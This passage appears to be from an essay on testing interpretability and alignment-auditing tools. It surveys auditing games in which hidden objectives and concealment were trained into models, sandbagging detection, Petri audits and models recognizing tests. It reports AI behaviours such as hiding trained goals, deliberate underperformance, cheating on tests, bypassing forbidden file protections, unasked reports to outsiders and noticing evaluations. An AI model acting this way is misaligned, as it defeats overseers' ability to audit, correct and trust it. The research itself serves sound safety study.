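Researchers can pass a good test and then make a claim it didn't cover. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their example is *refusal*, in which a model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
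|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | People can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would a particular change have made it refuse? | In this one run, the change would have caused a refusal |

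Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds only associations, which aren't enough to show that its directions are *the* model's concepts. Patching intervenes on the model, but that still isn't enough to show that a circuit is the only one.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence behind them. The study judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which may just be habits of speech in the field. Still, loose wording could help an assumption spread. For example, a paper might report that a circuit is enough for one behaviour on some prompts. Later papers might cite it as having found "the circuit" for that behaviour, and eventually people might count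 it as evidence that behaviours are located in circuits.

The proposed remedy is for each study to state what quantity it estimates, which changes to the model it considers, and which explanations its data can't distinguish. If only one of two iron filings is magnetized, looking at them and weighing them won't reveal a difference, however often this is repeated, but a magnet will reveal one at once. Similarly, one experiment of a different kind may do more to separate two explanations than a thousand more SAE results.

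This standard can be too demanding. Joshi and colleagues classify the claim that a component is *necessary* as counterfactual, and admit that such claims are exceptionally difficult to guarantee in practice. Most researchers would do better to make a weaker claim than to wait for evidence of necessity.

### Hiding something in a model

Some planted-truth tests favour the tool because they make its assumption true by design. The artificial activations used to test SAEs were sums of directions, and Tracr models do contain circuits. These tests can show that a tool fails even when its assumption is true, but not whether the assumption holds in an ordinary model. An alternative is to train a secret behaviour into a model and let training determine how the model stores it.

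In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team may also use several tools, so its success doesn't show which one was responsible. Nobody can repeat the game with the same people once they know the answer.

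Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead of people and tested many secrets instead of one. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

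The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. Each tool had 16 attempts at every model. Three of the tools are unusual ways of prompting:

- *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.
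- *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- *Prefilling* makes the model's reply begin with words that the investigator chose.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, in its plain form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
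| Chat and user sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the model's internals. SAEs helped little with any type of model, and the honesty vector made results worse, often because the steered model reported faults it didn't have.

SAEs did help in one case, where some models criticized proposed laws on AI. On one version of these models, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed latents related to AI regulation. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, an SAE showed latents for the format of programming-contest problems, which was a good clue to the cheating on tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Low scores therefore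 depend on both the SAE and this investigator, since a better investigator might have got more from the same latents.

How researchers plant a secret also affects which tool finds it. Text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, unsurprisingly, since continuing a document is close to what those models had practised. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it on both types with the stronger training. A benchmark with only the easiest type would therefore have made interpretability look quite useful.

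Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to show a narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that arises on its own. Their scoring also gives the investigator ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so the benchmark measures how often a tool misses a secret but not how often it suggests one that isn't there. Adding some models without any secret and penalizing false alarms would fix this with fairly little work.

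Another game tested for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The models' outputs alone were not enough to identify the sandbaggers. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigating team skipped SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Researchers who knew which models were sandbagging later applied published SAEs to two of them. They found latents that might have served as weak evidence, but disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team. This is hard to judge in hindsight because a suspicious latent is easier to notice once someone knows the model is sandbagging.

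Both studies used the same company's SAEs for the same Llama model, so the two lukewarm results aren't independent.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What made it look successful | Test that could have gone against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globules in animal tissue | The same unit seemed to appear in every tissue | A better-corrected lens | Muscle consisted of fibres, so the lens had produced the globules |
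| Free-cell formation | Nuclei seemed to appear before cells | Watching cells divide in algae and eggs | New cells come from old ones, but the cell remained the unit of life |
| Oncogenes | Grants and laboratories multiplied | Moving tumour DNA into other cells | A single gene could make a cell grow like a cancer |
| Serotonin gene and depression | 18 of 20 studies of specific stressors looked positive | Comparing the favourite genes with the rest of the genome | The favourites had no stronger link to depression |
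| "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT | A linear probe scored about 99% | A baseline that ignores flipped pieces, and edits to the activations | The code is real in one small model |
| SAEs | Large dictionaries of readable latents | Random models and SAEs with random parts | Several standard scores barely separated learned from random |
| Indirect-object circuit | The circuit kept 87% of the behaviour | Random circuits, and removal of the circuit | Its parts matter, but it is incomplete |

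The more useful tests usually added something the original method lacked, such as a different lens, another organism or the rest of the genome. Several of them refuted only part of a claim.

The claims in the AI rows are much narrower than those in the biological rows, so a passed test in AI is less useful to the next researcher, who is probably studying a different model.

### Petri and models that recognize tests

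A tool can have a questionable assumption without looking inside a model at all. Petri, a program for auditing how models behave, is an example. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation. In one, an AI system at a hospital finds a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments.
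2. An *auditor* model plays the user and invents the files and software that the situation needs.
3. The *target*, the model under test, responds over many turns. The auditor can go back and try another approach.
4. A *judge* model scores the transcript, by default on 36 scales, for things like deceiving the user.

Anthropic recreated in 15 minutes an experiment that had taken more than an afternoon to set up. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its sabotage tests. Petri is quick to use, shared and popular, much like the cancer researchers' package.

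*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the target model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use. This assumption could fail if the model notices the test and behaves better, or if it treats the situation as a story and acts out the plot.

Anthropic tested the second possibility using what was in effect a null baseline. Some models had reported a simulated company to outsiders after finding evidence of a crime there. The researchers then tried versions without the crime. In one, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said plainly that this was safe but that people should keep it quiet. Models reported the company less often, but some still did, so they were responding both to the wrongdoing and to how the scenario was set up.

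Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and in 26.5% when it didn't. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. Souly, Kirk and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking files, from suspicion caused by the task, such as a convenient chance to sabotage safety research. Only the first kind is clearly a defect of the tool. If a model would also suspect a test when given the same task in real use, its behaviour in the audit may still be representative.

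A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore measure a *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge model picks an audit transcript as more realistic than a real one. A perfect imitation should score about 50%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that ordinary Petri audits of coding work scored 4.6%.

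Anthropic and others have revised the tool several times. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added rewritten seeds and a classifier that sends back the auditor's implausible moves. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real code and instructions to copy from. Petri 3.0 came with an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the coding software that customers use (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor redraft each move after another copy of the target criticized its realism. In Lim and Neo (2026), *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the auditor takes over a real coding session partway through.

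| Revision | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Classifier and rewritten seeds | Claude models mentioned tests less, with a median drop of 47.3% |
| Real code and instructions | Win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% |
| Dish | Win rate in coding audits rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 |
| Redrafting each move | Win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5 |
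| Continuing real sessions | Win rate of 42%, against 43% for the real sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch |

The rows aren't comparable because the judges, tasks and real transcripts differ. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes another attempt, using a generator whose individual prompts were hard to tell from real ones. Giving the generator to the auditor didn't make whole audits more realistic.

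To test the assumption itself, we need to know whether behaviour changes as audits become more realistic. The evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, and it cheated about as often in realistic audits as in crude ones. When Anthropic revised its audits in January, most kinds of misbehaviour stayed at similar rates. Several models took fewer drastic steps unprompted, probably because the new audits hid the temptation better and some models never noticed it.

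Ahlqvist and colleagues found larger changes. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused to go along with harm that was stated openly, but did so more often when the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 stopped doing things like emailing a regulator unasked, because the realistic audits no longer combined clear wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The method made the situations less overt and more gradual as well as more lifelike, so the changes show that behaviour depends heavily on the details of a scenario, but not how much it depends on recognizing a test.

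The software around a model can also affect its evaluation results. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same added software raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum but left another model's score unchanged. It argues that every result should be reported with the whole configuration that produced it.

Petri does well on the tests above in one respect, because its users can measure one way its assumption fails and have published the bad results. But the measurement is incomplete. Anthropic improved Petri 2.0 by targeting models' *stated* suspicion that they were being tested, and said it had no concrete evidence of how much unstated suspicion fell with it. Revising scenarios until models stop mentioning tests may produce scenarios in which models notice the test and say nothing. The win rate partly guards against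 this, but a model that can pick out the test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the audit. Judges have also confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

Petri did less well on planted secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded 30.9% of the time when given summaries of Petri audits, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. They used the first version of Petri with its standard seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and were not meant to cover every odd behaviour.

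Lim and Neo found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bypassing a file's write protection after a written instruction forbade it, while two other models stopped entirely. This finding also has some outside confirmation, because Moonshot had already reported that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive. Lim and Neo knew about that report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful blind prediction, but the two sources of evidence are quite different.

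The most direct test would compare how often a model misbehaves in audits with how often it misbehaves in real use. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor large amounts of their internal traffic and have found misbehaviour there that audits had missed or underrepresented. Outside researchers can't see this traffic, and for many models with public weights, nobody collects comparable records. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral, but Meridian Labs can't run this comparison either unless a company shares its records.

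### Survivors, early failures and missing comparisons

The table of cases may be a biased sample, because people write histories of tools that succeeded or failed spectacularly and forget the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 new tools were sound, and historians wrote about 16 of those and 8 of the other 80. Two thirds of the tools in the books would be sound, compared with a fifth of all tools. The bias can also hide entrenchment, because researchers who never ran a null baseline have no embarrassing result to record. The cases are therefore better at showing how a test works than how often popular tools mislead people. Estimating that rate would require listing all the tools released in some period, before knowing how they turned out, and following every one.

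Early tests can also lead researchers to drop a good tool. In the invented numbers above, a sound tool passes each test with a probability of 0.8. If researchers dropped any tool that failed even one of three independent tests, they would lose 49% of the sound ones. New tools are also clumsy, so a sound one might pass only 40% of the time. It would then fail 60% of the time, compared with 80% for an unsound tool, which gives a failure a likelihood ratio of 0.75. A failure should therefore lower confidence in the tool from 50% to only about 43%. In *AuditBench*, the plain form of text completion scored no better than chat, and a researcher who had stopped there would have missed the best tool in the study. This is a good argument for continuing to fund a tool after a failure, but it doesn't justify relying on the tool in the meantime, particularly to certify that a model is safe.

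The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the tool. Whether interpretability would have gone further or less far without SAEs is a counterfactual question about a single history, on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

But researchers can run a small version of the comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some investigators Petri's summaries and had others study the same models without them. Those who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Investigators with the summaries spotted models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for those without. But they found a concern for animal welfare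 only 37 times, compared with 60.

These were short investigations by one AI model, whereas researchers in a field have years to notice what they are missing. A funder could run the same comparison with human teams, randomly giving half of them the tool and recording which ideas each team tried and whether it succeeded. Every round would need newly trained models, because a team that has learned a model's secret can't investigate it again.
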